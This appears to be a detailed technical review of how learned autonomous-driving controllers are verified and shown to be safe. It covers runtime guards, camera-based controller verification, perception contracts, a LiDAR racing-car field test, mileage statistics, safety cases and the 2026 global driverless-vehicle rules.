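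The guard can also warn the planner, but this helps only if the planner can respond in time. In one simulator, the planner had enough time to change lanes before the guard had to brake, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In another, the planner reacted too late or not at all, and every run ended early.

### Guards in industry

At least two large suppliers have published formal rules that could serve as guards. Mobileye's RSS sets minimum distances. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, as Wang and colleagues describe it, assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking. When the procedures of two road users are about to overlap, the rule requires them to move apart. As long as the situation is safe, both rules let another system choose the manoeuvre, and that system could be a learned planner.

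A published rule is far from a proof about a production car. The manufacturer would also have to show that its software applies the rule correctly, that the brakes and sensors meet the rule's assumptions, and that the guard can always override the learned planner. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) describes Halos, the company's current safety system, as a combination of hardware, software, tools and models for AI-driven vehicles. This description is not evidence for any of these points.

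Research on end-to-end driving, in which one learned system turns sensor data into a planned path, is not much further along. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public papers report better test results rather than formal guarantees, though some systems include emergency-braking modules or filters that reject certain routes. The survey predicts that practical systems will need a runtime mechanism to monitor or constrain the learned planner, and says that developers can add one without giving up end-to-end learning.

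## Controllers that steer from camera images

The proofs and guards described so far start from numbers such as the gap between the two cars and their speeds, but a camera supplies pixels. Some cars use one program to estimate the gap from the image and another to choose the action, while others use a single network to turn the image directly into a steering command. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that verification usually assumes the system knows the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least within some error, and argue that this assumption does not hold in real autonomous systems.

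### No formula for what a road looks like

Verifying a car-following controller starts with defining the permitted inputs, such as every gap from 40 to 100 m. For a controller that steers by camera, the definition would have to include every image the road can produce, in any light and weather. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway. They note that the definition would have to cover every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established method for describing the range of real-world images mathematically.

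The usual substitute is the set of all images that can be made from one image by changing each pixel value by up to a fixed amount ε. This works for faint noise but not for the change from day to night. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a patch of road has a brightness of 0.6 by day and 0.1 at night. The set includes the night image only if ε is at least 0.5, but it then also includes images in which neighbouring pixels jump at random between dark and white. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that no camera could take such pictures, so a bound that has to cover them is irrelevant to night driving.

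### Pixel noise and moving objects

Most work on checking image networks still uses small pixel changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems in a yearly contest for tools that check networks in isolation. One problem uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters and changes anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Another uses networks that recognise German traffic signs. In a third, each value may change by 1/255, which is the smallest step in an ordinary digital image and far less than the change caused by a cloud passing in front of the sun. These problems also concern one image at a time, so a proof that a network reads a sign correctly does not establish where the car goes.

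A better set of images follows from how objects move. To a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a car 1.8 m wide spans 28.8 pixels at 20 m and 30.3 pixels at 19 m. Thousands of pixel values change between the two images, but they all depend on one unknown, the distance to the car.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build on this idea in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They divide the scene into objects and give each object its own motion, such as a rotation or a shift that depends on the state. For a range of states, they compute lower and upper bounds on every pixel as linear functions of the motion. They then combine the objects into one image and pass these bounds through the network and the equations of motion. The result is a guaranteed over-approximation of the states the system can reach.

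Tests of the method so far have used a cart that balances a pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm, all in simple computer-drawn scenes. A pendulum is a rigid bar that turns about a point, so its angle determines exactly how it looks in the image. For road scenes, someone would have to supply a similar rule for how every vehicle, shadow and patch of wet asphalt looks.

### Images from a learned generator

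Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate images like those from the camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of the centre-line marking is visible. They trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

They connected this generator to the steering network. The combined network had 4 inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing tools to check. They divided the states into small cells, bounded the steering commands possible in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

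The generator is unlikely to reproduce exactly any of the real images it was trained on, so Katz and colleagues measured how far each one lies from the closest generated image. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore covers few or none of the training images, and Estornell and colleagues warn that learned generators may fail to give true over-approximations for this reason. If the distance is small, the network would plausibly steer similarly on the real image, but that would need a separate proof.

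The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a car-following version. One network generates an image of the view from a car with another vehicle a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The tools must show that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for all inputs within small ranges.

### Bounding the error of perception

If a car first estimates distances and then acts on them, engineers can bound the error of the estimate and leave the images out of the safety proof. A perception contract does this. For each true state *x*, it names a set *M*(*x*) of estimates that the vision system may return. Given a set *R* of safe states, the contract must meet two conditions:

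- **Conformance:** in every state in *R*, and in all permitted weather, the actual estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** from every state in *R*, the controller's response to any estimate in *M*(*x*) leads back into *R*.

Together they make *R* an invariant. In the earlier example, a follower at 30 m/s may coast only if the gap exceeds 68.75 m. If the contract allows estimates up to 10 percent too long, a measured gap of 68.75 m could be as short as 62.5 m, so the follower must measure more than 75.6 m before it coasts.

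Correctness can be established by an ordinary proof about states and actions, but conformance depends on the vision network and the images, so researchers check it against data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) used contracts for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. It also identified conditions, such as a low sun, in which the system might be unsafe.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the idea while the car drives. Since the car doesn't know its true state, they reverse the contract by inferring which true states could have produced the current estimate. The controller then responds to the riskiest of those states. They trained a neural network to make this inference using 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states.

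The correction was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane, using learned vision but conventional controllers. The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. When the controllers received exact positions, all 54 runs were safe. With the learned vision, 45 runs ended in a collision or a lane departure, all in bad weather. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and made the runs only 2.8 percent longer on average.

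In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the inferred set. Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the set always contains the true state, but on test data it did so only 91.2 percent of the time. The 33 rescues are therefore test results that the proof does not guarantee.

A contract must also bound some quantity, such as a distance. An end-to-end network that turns pixels into steering never outputs a distance, so its verifier has to work from the images.

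### Steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues checked four end-to-end networks in CARLA. Each steers a car from a single front camera, while a conventional controller holds the speed at 20 mph (8.94 m/s). They used a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter bends, leaving out the arterial's intersections.

For each road, they first trained a large network, the teacher, to copy an algorithm that steers towards a point ahead on the planned path. They refined it with DAgger, which collects corrections for the learner's own mistakes. The training used no human driving. They then trained smaller student networks to copy the teacher, because larger networks take more computation to verify. Each road has one student trained only in clear weather and a wider one trained in clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

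The highway students take 84-by-28-pixel images as input and have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons. On the arterial, students needed larger images to pass their driving tests, which raised the counts to 50,944 and 101,888. The largest student has almost as many neurons as its teacher, which has about 107,000 and which nobody tried to verify.

The set of images comes from pairs. At each camera position, the simulator renders the view in clear weather and again in, say, fog. The verified set contains every blend of the two:

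*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_fog − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

At *s* = 0 the image is clear, and at *s* = 1 the fog has its full rendered strength, so the verifier has to handle one unknown number instead of thousands of pixel values. The clear and foggy images must come from exactly the same position, or their difference would include a change of view. Real drives cannot supply such pairs. Ghalan and colleagues also tried a physical formula for fog. It matched the look of CARLA's fog fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog.

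They cut the range of *s* into 16 pieces, applied the linear bounds described in an earlier section to each piece, and kept the worst result. With only four pieces, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the permitted error, which would have left that network uncertified.

### From lane width to steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 m wide, and the car is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has 0.668 m (2.19 ft) of clearance on each side.

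A steady steering error turns the car gradually, so its sideways drift grows with the square of time. For a small error Δδ that lasts *T* seconds, the drift is

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ/(2*L*),

where *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the axles, 3.005 m. With *T* = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 m. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

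The 1.85 seconds represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted this value to the highway drives, using the steering bias at which cars began to leave their lane. They used the same value for the arterial road.

At points along the route (133 on the arterial), the verifier bounds how far the disturbance can move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. It averages these deviations over the route, so positive and negative values cancel. The disturbance can differ in strength from point to point. The verifier certifies the network if the worst possible average stays within the tolerance.

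The table compares these verdicts with three test laps in each condition. The offsets are the largest distances from the lane centre, in feet, and the limit is 2.19 feet.

| Trained in | Tested in | Highway: offset | Highway: verdict | Arterial: offset | Arterial: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Clear | 0.91 | Certified (trivially) | 1.37 | Certified (trivially) |
| Clear only | Fog | 1.32 | Certified | Left lane | Not certified |
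| Clear only | Night | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| All four | Clear | 0.39 | Certified (trivially) | 1.30 | Certified (trivially) |
| All four | Fog | 0.37 | Certified | 1.95 | Not certified |
| All four | Night | 0.85 | Certified | 1.00 | Not certified |
| All four | Low sun | 0.54 | Certified | 2.19 | Certified |

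The clear-weather certificates are trivial because the clear image is the reference, so the deviation is zero. In the other twelve cases, no network that left its lane received a certificate. All six highway verdicts match how the networks drove, but Ghalan and colleagues chose both the averaging and the 1.85 seconds on that road, so the arterial is the fairer test. Four of the six verdicts match there, and the other two networks were denied certificates but drove within the limit.

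However, the certificates do not track how well a network drives. On the arterial, the network trained in all four conditions has a certificate for low sun, where it strayed by the full 2.19 ft, but none for night, where it strayed by only 1.00 ft. For night, the verifier found a pattern of strengths, varying from point to point, that pushed the average to 1.21 times the tolerance. The test laps could not include such a pattern because CARLA applies one strength to the whole road.

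Ghalan and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty on the arterial to the road itself, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, against 45 to 63 m on the highway. They ruled out network size and image resolution as causes. They also trained sixteen more students, none of which passed a stricter driving test. Because the comparison covers only two roads, their explanation rests on eliminating other causes.

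### Failures between two rendered conditions

A network's reaction need not grow steadily with the strength of the fog. Suppose the steering deviation is

ReLU(*s*) − 2 ReLU(*s* − ½).

It is 0 in clear weather (*s* = 0) and 0 in full fog (*s* = 1), but ½ in between. Anyone who checked only those two cases would conclude that fog has no effect.

On the arterial, the network trained in clear weather had a larger average bias at partial strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. In fog, the bias was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. Checking only the fully rendered conditions would have certified the network for both, even though it left its lane on every lap in both. The network failed certification for both when the bias was bounded over the whole range of strengths.

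This is the study's main finding, and it is a good reason to bound the whole range. But the intermediate strengths cannot explain why the car left its lane, though Ghalan and colleagues suggest they do, because the laps took place in the fully rendered conditions, where the computed bias was within the tolerance. In low sun on the highway, the network trained in clear weather also left its lane, although the bias stayed within the tolerance at every strength.

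In at least three of the five failures, the criterion would have predicted a safe drive under the same condition in which the car failed, so a bias within the tolerance does not ensure that the car stays in its lane. Ordinary test laps had also exposed these failures already. A network that passes at both ends of the tested range but fails in the middle would be a new finding, but Ghalan and colleagues leave driving tests at intermediate strengths to future work.

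### What the steering certificate leaves out

Averaging probably explains part of the mismatch. Suppose fog causes a steering error of five times the tolerance at two neighbouring points on the arterial and none at the other 131. The average error is 10/133, or about 0.08 of the tolerance, so the network passes easily. But the two points are 1.6 seconds apart, and holding the fivefold error for that long moves the car 2.5 m sideways. Ghalan and colleagues had first judged each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. A measure of sustained error over a few seconds would be closer to what pushes a car out of its lane than either the average or the worst image.

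If the reference is the network's own clear-weather output, the check misses any error present in all weather. A network that always steers one degree too far left would pass if fog never changed its output. Test drives in clear weather can catch this error, but the tolerance still allows the full 2.19 ft for the disturbance alone. On the arterial, the network trained in clear weather strays by up to 1.37 ft even without fog.

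The fitted constant also affects the results, because the tolerance depends on its square. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict holds over a range of values that includes 1.5 seconds, roughly a human driver's reaction time to a surprise. On the arterial, using 1.5 seconds would lower the worst fog bias from 1.01 to 0.66, well inside the tolerance. The low-sun bias would fall from 1.87 to 1.23, still outside the tolerance, so only the low-sun finding would hold. Even 1.8 seconds would bring the fog bias within tolerance, at 0.96.

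A half-strength blend also does not match thinner fog. Suppose the rendered fog lets through 10 percent of the light from objects 50 m away and 1 percent from objects 100 m away. A half-and-half blend with the clear image lets through 55 percent and 50.5 percent, while real fog that let through 55 percent at 50 m would let through only about 30 percent at 100 m. The blends are far more realistic than random pixel noise, but a failure at a blend strength of 0.41 may not occur in any real fog.

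The images also come from fixed camera positions. Once the car drifts sideways, its camera shows a view that is not in the set, and the network may react differently. Small errors cause the same problem in imitation learning, and a single-image bound does not remove it.

Ghalan and colleagues say that one arterial bound covers more than anyone could drive or sample, because ten strengths at each of 133 points give 10¹³³ combinations. This overstates the advantage. Each term in the average depends on the strength at only one point, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each point, and running the network on 1,330 images would find it. The bound's actual advantage is that it also covers all the strengths between those ten.

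Finally, the property concerns lane-keeping. It does not cover other vehicles or guarantee freedom from collisions, and the network cannot brake. The study proves a limit on an average steering deviation over a precisely defined set of images, for networks small enough to analyse in minutes. The further conclusion that the car stays in its lane depends on a fitted constant and on test laps.

### The gap to current driving models

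Current research models are much larger. Many are vision-language-action models, which combine image recognition and language-based reasoning with choosing a driving action. *FlashDrive* (2026) works with one called Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters. The larger highway network in the steering study has roughly 90,000, judging by its layer sizes and assuming filters of the usual size, so Alpamayo has more than 100,000 times as many.

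Alpamayo takes 717 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 30 m/s covers 21.5 m in that time. *FlashDrive* raises the rate from 1.4 to 6.6 decisions a second, partly by reusing computation from earlier video frames. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) cuts computation 53.5 percent by choosing which layers to run in each scene. Both methods make such models more practical for driving but probably harder to verify. If a decision depends on earlier frames, the verifier has to consider sequences of images. If the active layers change with the scene, it has to cover every possible selection of layers and the rule for choosing them.

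A network's type, as well as its parameter count, can make it hard to verify. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a classifier with 138 million parameters, although its inclusion doesn't mean any tool solves that problem. The contest's transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have only two or three layers. The designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify, and these networks classify about 60 percent of their test images correctly.

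According to recent surveys, the large models still lack guarantees. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists formal verification among the tools the field still needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* considers reachability analysis difficult to scale to camera-based driving among many road users. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews systems in which a vision-language model plans the drive, sets a controller's parameters, shapes the training reward or drives the car itself. It finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

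None of these sources reports a proof that a current vision-language driving model keeps its lane or avoids collisions, but researchers can check the actions such a model proposes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAuto, which translates traffic rules into formal constraints and tests predicted actions against them. SanDRA, described earlier, checks a language model's driving decisions in a similar way.

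Like the guards in the previous section, these checks work for a network of any size, but they need the positions of the other road users. A car that relies on cameras gets those positions from another learned network, so a guarantee for the whole car would need a bound on that network's errors. For the vision-based cruise controller in CARLA, the inferred bound failed in almost 9 percent of test cases.

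## What a proof leaves open once the car is on the road

If a vision system misjudges distances, the car no longer matches the model used in its proof. Most of the studies described so far use only simulators, so they cannot show how often this happens on a real car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) proved that small neural networks steer a model of a racing car safely, then used the same networks to steer a real car down a corridor.

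### A verified car that hit the wall

The car was an F1/10, a miniature racer that can reach 40 mph (18 m/s), but the researchers fixed the throttle to cap its speed at about 2.4 m/s. It carried a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Ten times a second, a neural network read the distances along 21 beams and chose a steering angle. The researchers trained twelve such networks by reinforcement learning, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a more stable successor.

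The model consisted of a corridor with a right-angled turn, equations for the car's motion, and a formula that gives each beam's reading from the positions of the car and the walls. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm band in the middle of the corridor. The property to be proved was that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall for seven seconds, long enough to take the turn and reach about the middle of the next corridor. The reachability tool Verisig checked the band in strips 0.5 cm wide, and in narrower strips where that failed. It proved the property for ten of the twelve networks and ran out of time on the other two.

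A full scan from this LiDAR has 1,081 beams. Verisig proved nearly all the strips for one network with 41 beams and could not finish verifying any network with 61. About a tenth of the computing time went to the networks, and the rest went to modeling the car and its beams. This was partly because a beam that points near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both cases.

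The researchers then tested each network in a real corridor with the same dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unaltered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker condition than the one the proof guarantees.

| Networks | Runs in each setting | Safe, surfaces covered | Safe, corridor as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
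| Six verified, trained with TD3 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Four verified, trained with DDPG | 40 | 35 | 14 |
| Two not verified, trained with DDPG | 20 | 19 | 8 |

In the model, a verified network cannot bring the car within 30 cm of a wall. In the real corridor, verified networks hit a wall in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 with them uncovered. One network crashed in all ten of its uncovered runs, within 70 seconds of driving. Its proof covered about a hundred strips, each of which took more than an hour to compute.

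The LiDAR caused the mismatch. When a reflective surface deflects a beam, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction, and the model does not include such readings. Of the beams that did return, more than 90 percent gave distances within 5 cm of the model's prediction. Some beams still failed to return after most of the surfaces were covered, and those missing beams caused the remaining crashes.

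Ivanov and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting five random beams near the turn in simulation. Four of the networks then completed 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of their simulated runs safely. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. If the model had included these faults, the check would correctly have failed, because these networks do crash when beams go missing. The researchers also tried to train networks that could cope with the faults, but the algorithms they used were not good enough.

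The paper concludes that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model. The table only partly supports this. When the surfaces were covered, the two unverified networks did as well as the verified ones, so the verification result did not distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones. The runs do show that the car mostly behaved as the model predicted while its beams returned.

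The effort needed for each proof may be more informative than its result. In the uncovered corridor, the seven networks that passed with 0.5 cm strips were safe in 52 of 70 runs, while the three that needed narrower strips were safe in 12 of 30. A network that needs narrow strips reacts strongly to small changes in its input, so it may also react more strongly to missing beams. But all six TD3 networks are in the first group, so the difference may come from the training algorithm. The one DDPG network in that group was safe in only two of ten runs.

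### Other ways for the car to leave the model

A car with several kinds of sensor has some chance of noticing a fault like this, because radar may still detect a wall that LiDAR misses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this redundancy as a reason for combining cameras, LiDAR and radar. Software can also look for readings that make no physical sense, such as a wall that vanishes for a tenth of a second.

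The equations of motion can also be wrong. The racing-car model assumes that the tyres never slide sideways, which is reasonable at 2.4 m/s but not at the car's top speed of 18 m/s. Engineers can detect such errors by comparing the car's predicted and actual positions. Braking is harder to monitor, because ordinary driving rarely uses the full strength of the brakes. Brakes that are weaker than the proof assumes may go unnoticed until an emergency stop.

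Other drivers can break the limits that a proof assumes for them. The car can measure that the vehicle ahead is braking harder than the assumed limit, but by then it is too late to leave a longer gap.

Late decisions are just as dangerous. In the running example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the follower decides at least once a second, so it is allowed to coast when the cars' centres are 70 m apart, which leaves 65 m from bumper to bumper. Suppose the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s² just as the follower decides to coast, and a crowded scene slows the computer so that the next decision comes 1.5 seconds later. The follower then brakes at 5 m/s² but still hits the lead car at 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). A timer in the software can record every late decision, but tests on a lightly loaded computer may never produce one.

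The verifier also checks a file of weights, but the car runs compiled code on a chip that may round numbers differently. If a network picks the action with the largest output, a tiny rounding difference can turn "brake" into "idle" when two outputs are nearly equal. Running both versions on the same inputs will reveal some of these cases. Ghalan and colleagues point to software with its own machine-checked proofs, such as the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. These proofs suit explicit rules, so they can be more useful for a guard than for a network. They don't prevent a broken sensor or a loose wire, so safety-critical hardware needs backups.

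No monitor will raise an alarm if the property leaves out something important. If the property only requires the car to keep its distance from the car ahead, the proof still holds when the car stops on a railway crossing. Engineers find such omissions by studying incidents or by asking what else the car should never do.

Fulton and colleagues recommend that a system state the assumptions behind its safety rules and check them continually while it runs. The system then needs a response for when a check fails. In experiments they call exploratory, a program learned the effects of its own actions in a video game and built better safety constraints than those the researchers had supplied. A car would have to finish its new model and proof before the danger arrived, so for now it needs a fallback prepared in advance.

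### What miles without a crash can show

Driving on real roads requires no model of the world, and it includes reflective walls and late decisions even if nobody anticipated them. Unlike a proof, it supports claims about how often crashes happen.

Suppose crashes occur independently, on average once every *D* kilometres. The probability of driving *d* kilometres without one is

e^(−*d*/*D*).

To claim with 95 percent confidence that crashes are rarer than this, the car must drive so far that a clean record would have at most a 5 percent chance if the rate really were one per *D* kilometres:

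e^(−*d*/*D*) ≤ 0.05, which gives *d* ≥ *D* ln 20 ≈ 3*D*.

The required distance is therefore about three times the mean distance between crashes, and the same rule works for hours. Topan, Anand and colleagues point out in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that a target of one failure in 20,000 hours requires roughly 60,000 hours without a failure. They say that most targets for fatal crashes allow one per 10 million to 100 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need between 3.4 and 34 years to drive three times that many hours.

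These figures assume no crashes. After one crash, the required distance rises to about 4.7*D*. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, showing an improvement takes about 6.62 billion test kilometres. That is ten times the mean distance between fatal accidents, enough to support the claim even if four occur during testing.

The rule also shows how little a short test establishes. The racing car's best result, ten safe runs out of ten, supports only a claim that fewer than 26 percent of such runs end in a crash. A thousand crash-free runs, like those of the highway networks described earlier, lower that figure to 0.3 percent.

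Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles (322 million km) by August 2026. If a kind of event never happened in that distance, the record supports a rate below one per 67 million miles. Sixty-seven million miles is less than half the mean distance between fatal accidents on the motorway in the estimate above, so even a record with no fatal accidents could not show that the cars are safer than drivers there. But a more common kind of crash that happens once per million miles will have occurred about 200 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 14 percent.

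Citing its safety data, the company says its cars already make roads safer in the cities it serves. This claim relies on a comparison with human drivers, so it depends on whether the human figures cover similar streets and count minor crashes the same way. An outside analyst needs both the individual crash reports and the total mileage to check this.

Topan and colleagues add that test driving must match the mix of driving that customers will do. Motorway miles don't show how safely a car handles city junctions. A car can also have a good average safety record while its risk falls mostly on one group. They cite Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall, but most of its crashes involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

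### One software version and one model

A measured crash rate applies only to the software version that was driving. Fulton and colleagues argue that under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification must restart the whole certification. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every eight weeks. Each version then collects 32 million miles, enough to support a rate of at most about one event per 11 million miles if none occurs. After a small change, it would be reasonable to count earlier miles too, but only with an argument that the change could not have made the car more dangerous. This argument is usually hardest to make for a retrained network.

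A proof about a model covers every permitted state, however rare, and if the network is small, a developer can repeat the network check overnight for a new version. But the proof does not show how often the real car behaves in ways the model doesn't allow. The racing car's proofs were equally valid for the network that was safe in nine of its ten runs in the uncovered corridor and for the one that was safe in none.

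### Conformal bounds

Some guarantees hold with a stated probability instead of in every case. A common method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose engineers compare a camera's distance estimates with the true distances in 99 situations and rank the errors by size. If the hundredth situation comes from the same source, so that every ordering of the hundred errors is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the earlier errors.

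This argument does not depend on the network's size or structure, so it also works for vision networks that are far too large to verify. But it assumes that all orderings are equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. Calibrating a car in summer and then driving it in fog violates this assumption. So does changing the controller, because a new controller takes the car into different states.

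A 95 percent bound on the error of each estimate is also weak protection for a whole drive. At ten estimates a second, a one-minute drive contains 600, and on average up to 30 of them may have errors above the bound. Engineers can instead record the largest error in each drive and compute the bound from those. A proof that the car is safe whenever its errors stay below that bound would then imply that at least 95 percent of drives are collision-free, if everything else in the model held. To raise that to all but one drive in a million, they would need to record at least 999,999 drives.

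### How proof and mileage combine in a safety case

Developers collect their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. They divide the overall claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. A proof can support the claim that a guard prevents collisions under listed assumptions, while tests and road data support the claim that those assumptions hold.

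A proof can greatly reduce the test driving needed to show that crashes are rare. Suppose a proof shows that a follower avoids the lead car whenever its distance estimate is within 10 percent of the truth and the other assumptions hold. A crash then requires a bad estimate when the lead car brakes hard. Suppose bad estimates and hard braking each happen once per 1,000 hours, and a bad estimate lasts one second. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 3.6 billion hours, but a few thousand hours of driving are enough to support each rate separately.

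But if both happen only in heavy rain, which accounts for 1 percent of driving, they coincide once in 36 million hours, a hundred times as often. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the two are independent, because a proof about car-following cannot show this.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed, such as a shiny wall deflecting a laser beam. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components, and UL 4600 extends it to the whole autonomous product. According to Ghalan and colleagues, all four assume that engineers can list the ways a component may fail, which is hardest to do for the end-to-end networks that drive best. They describe current practice as a cycle of testing and patching, and say that automotive validation has barely begun to adopt the kind of formal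 verification they use.

Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* describes a three-month audit in which the engineering firm Edge Case compared the driverless-truck company's safety case with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance. Edge Case examined the structure of the argument and a sample of the evidence, and found the case well structured and in line with industry practice. According to Truck News, safety cases usually contain engineering analyses, simulations, track tests and road data, which suggests that companies can follow UL 4600 without a formal proof. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora says he had no part in choosing the project or influencing the findings.

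A UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements because the major car markets don't all belong to the same one. Manufacturers must run audited safety management, use credible tests, show that the system poses "no unreasonable risk", and monitor its performance after sale. An official of the working party behind the rules expected them to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an effective date only about a month after the vote.

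Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the system has to match or exceed the safety of a careful, competent person at the wheel, and that it may not keep learning in ways that change it during a drive. The second rule helps verification because a proof about a network's weights no longer applies once the weights change.

The rules do not appear to require formal proof. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as the methods of validation, together with a safety case and monitoring after deployment. Regulators chose the safety case over a single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which covers the January draft. A manufacturer could presumably include a proof as evidence, but its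 weight may depend on how authorities interpret the rules. Guidance on evidence was still in draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

NVIDIA sells tools for producing such evidence. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Halos SAFE as a framework that tests driving scenarios in simulation and assesses the results against safety requirements. Halos SAFE appears to be the current name for the framework in the brief by Topan and colleagues, which is meant to provide statistical evidence rather than proof. One of the brief's checks replays a recorded drive in the simulator with the same software and measures the simulator's error by any difference from the real outcome. Formal methods have a small role in the framework, such as a reachability calculation that helps determine which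 obstacles matter for safety. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that Halos SAFE is neither a certification nor a guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

### Questions for an assessor

A manufacturer that says it has formally verified its driving system should be able to answer six questions.

1. **Which property did it prove?** The assessor should ask for the formula itself. "Verified steering" might mean only that fog changes the average steering command by less than a set amount.
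2. **From which starting states?** Recorded drives can show how much of ordinary driving falls inside the permitted set. If a car spends a tenth of its time closer to the car ahead than the proof allows, the guarantee does not cover that time.
3. **What may other road users do?** The answer should include numbers, such as the hardest braking by a lead car, and a count of how often real traffic exceeded them. It should also say whether a vehicle can enter the lane.
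4. **For how long does the guarantee hold?** If the proof covers seven seconds, the manufacturer should show that every run ends in a permitted starting state, so that the proof applies again.
5. **Which component does the proof cover?** It may cover the learned network, a guard or only a planned path, and it should identify the software version. Waymo, for instance, has a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer is itself partly AI, so a proof that relied on it would have to cover it as well.
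6. **What happens when an assumption fails?** The manufacturer should say how the car notices, how long that takes and what the car does next. If the car cannot notice, as the racing car could not when its laser beams went missing, the assessor should ask how often the assumption fails and how many hours of driving support that figure.
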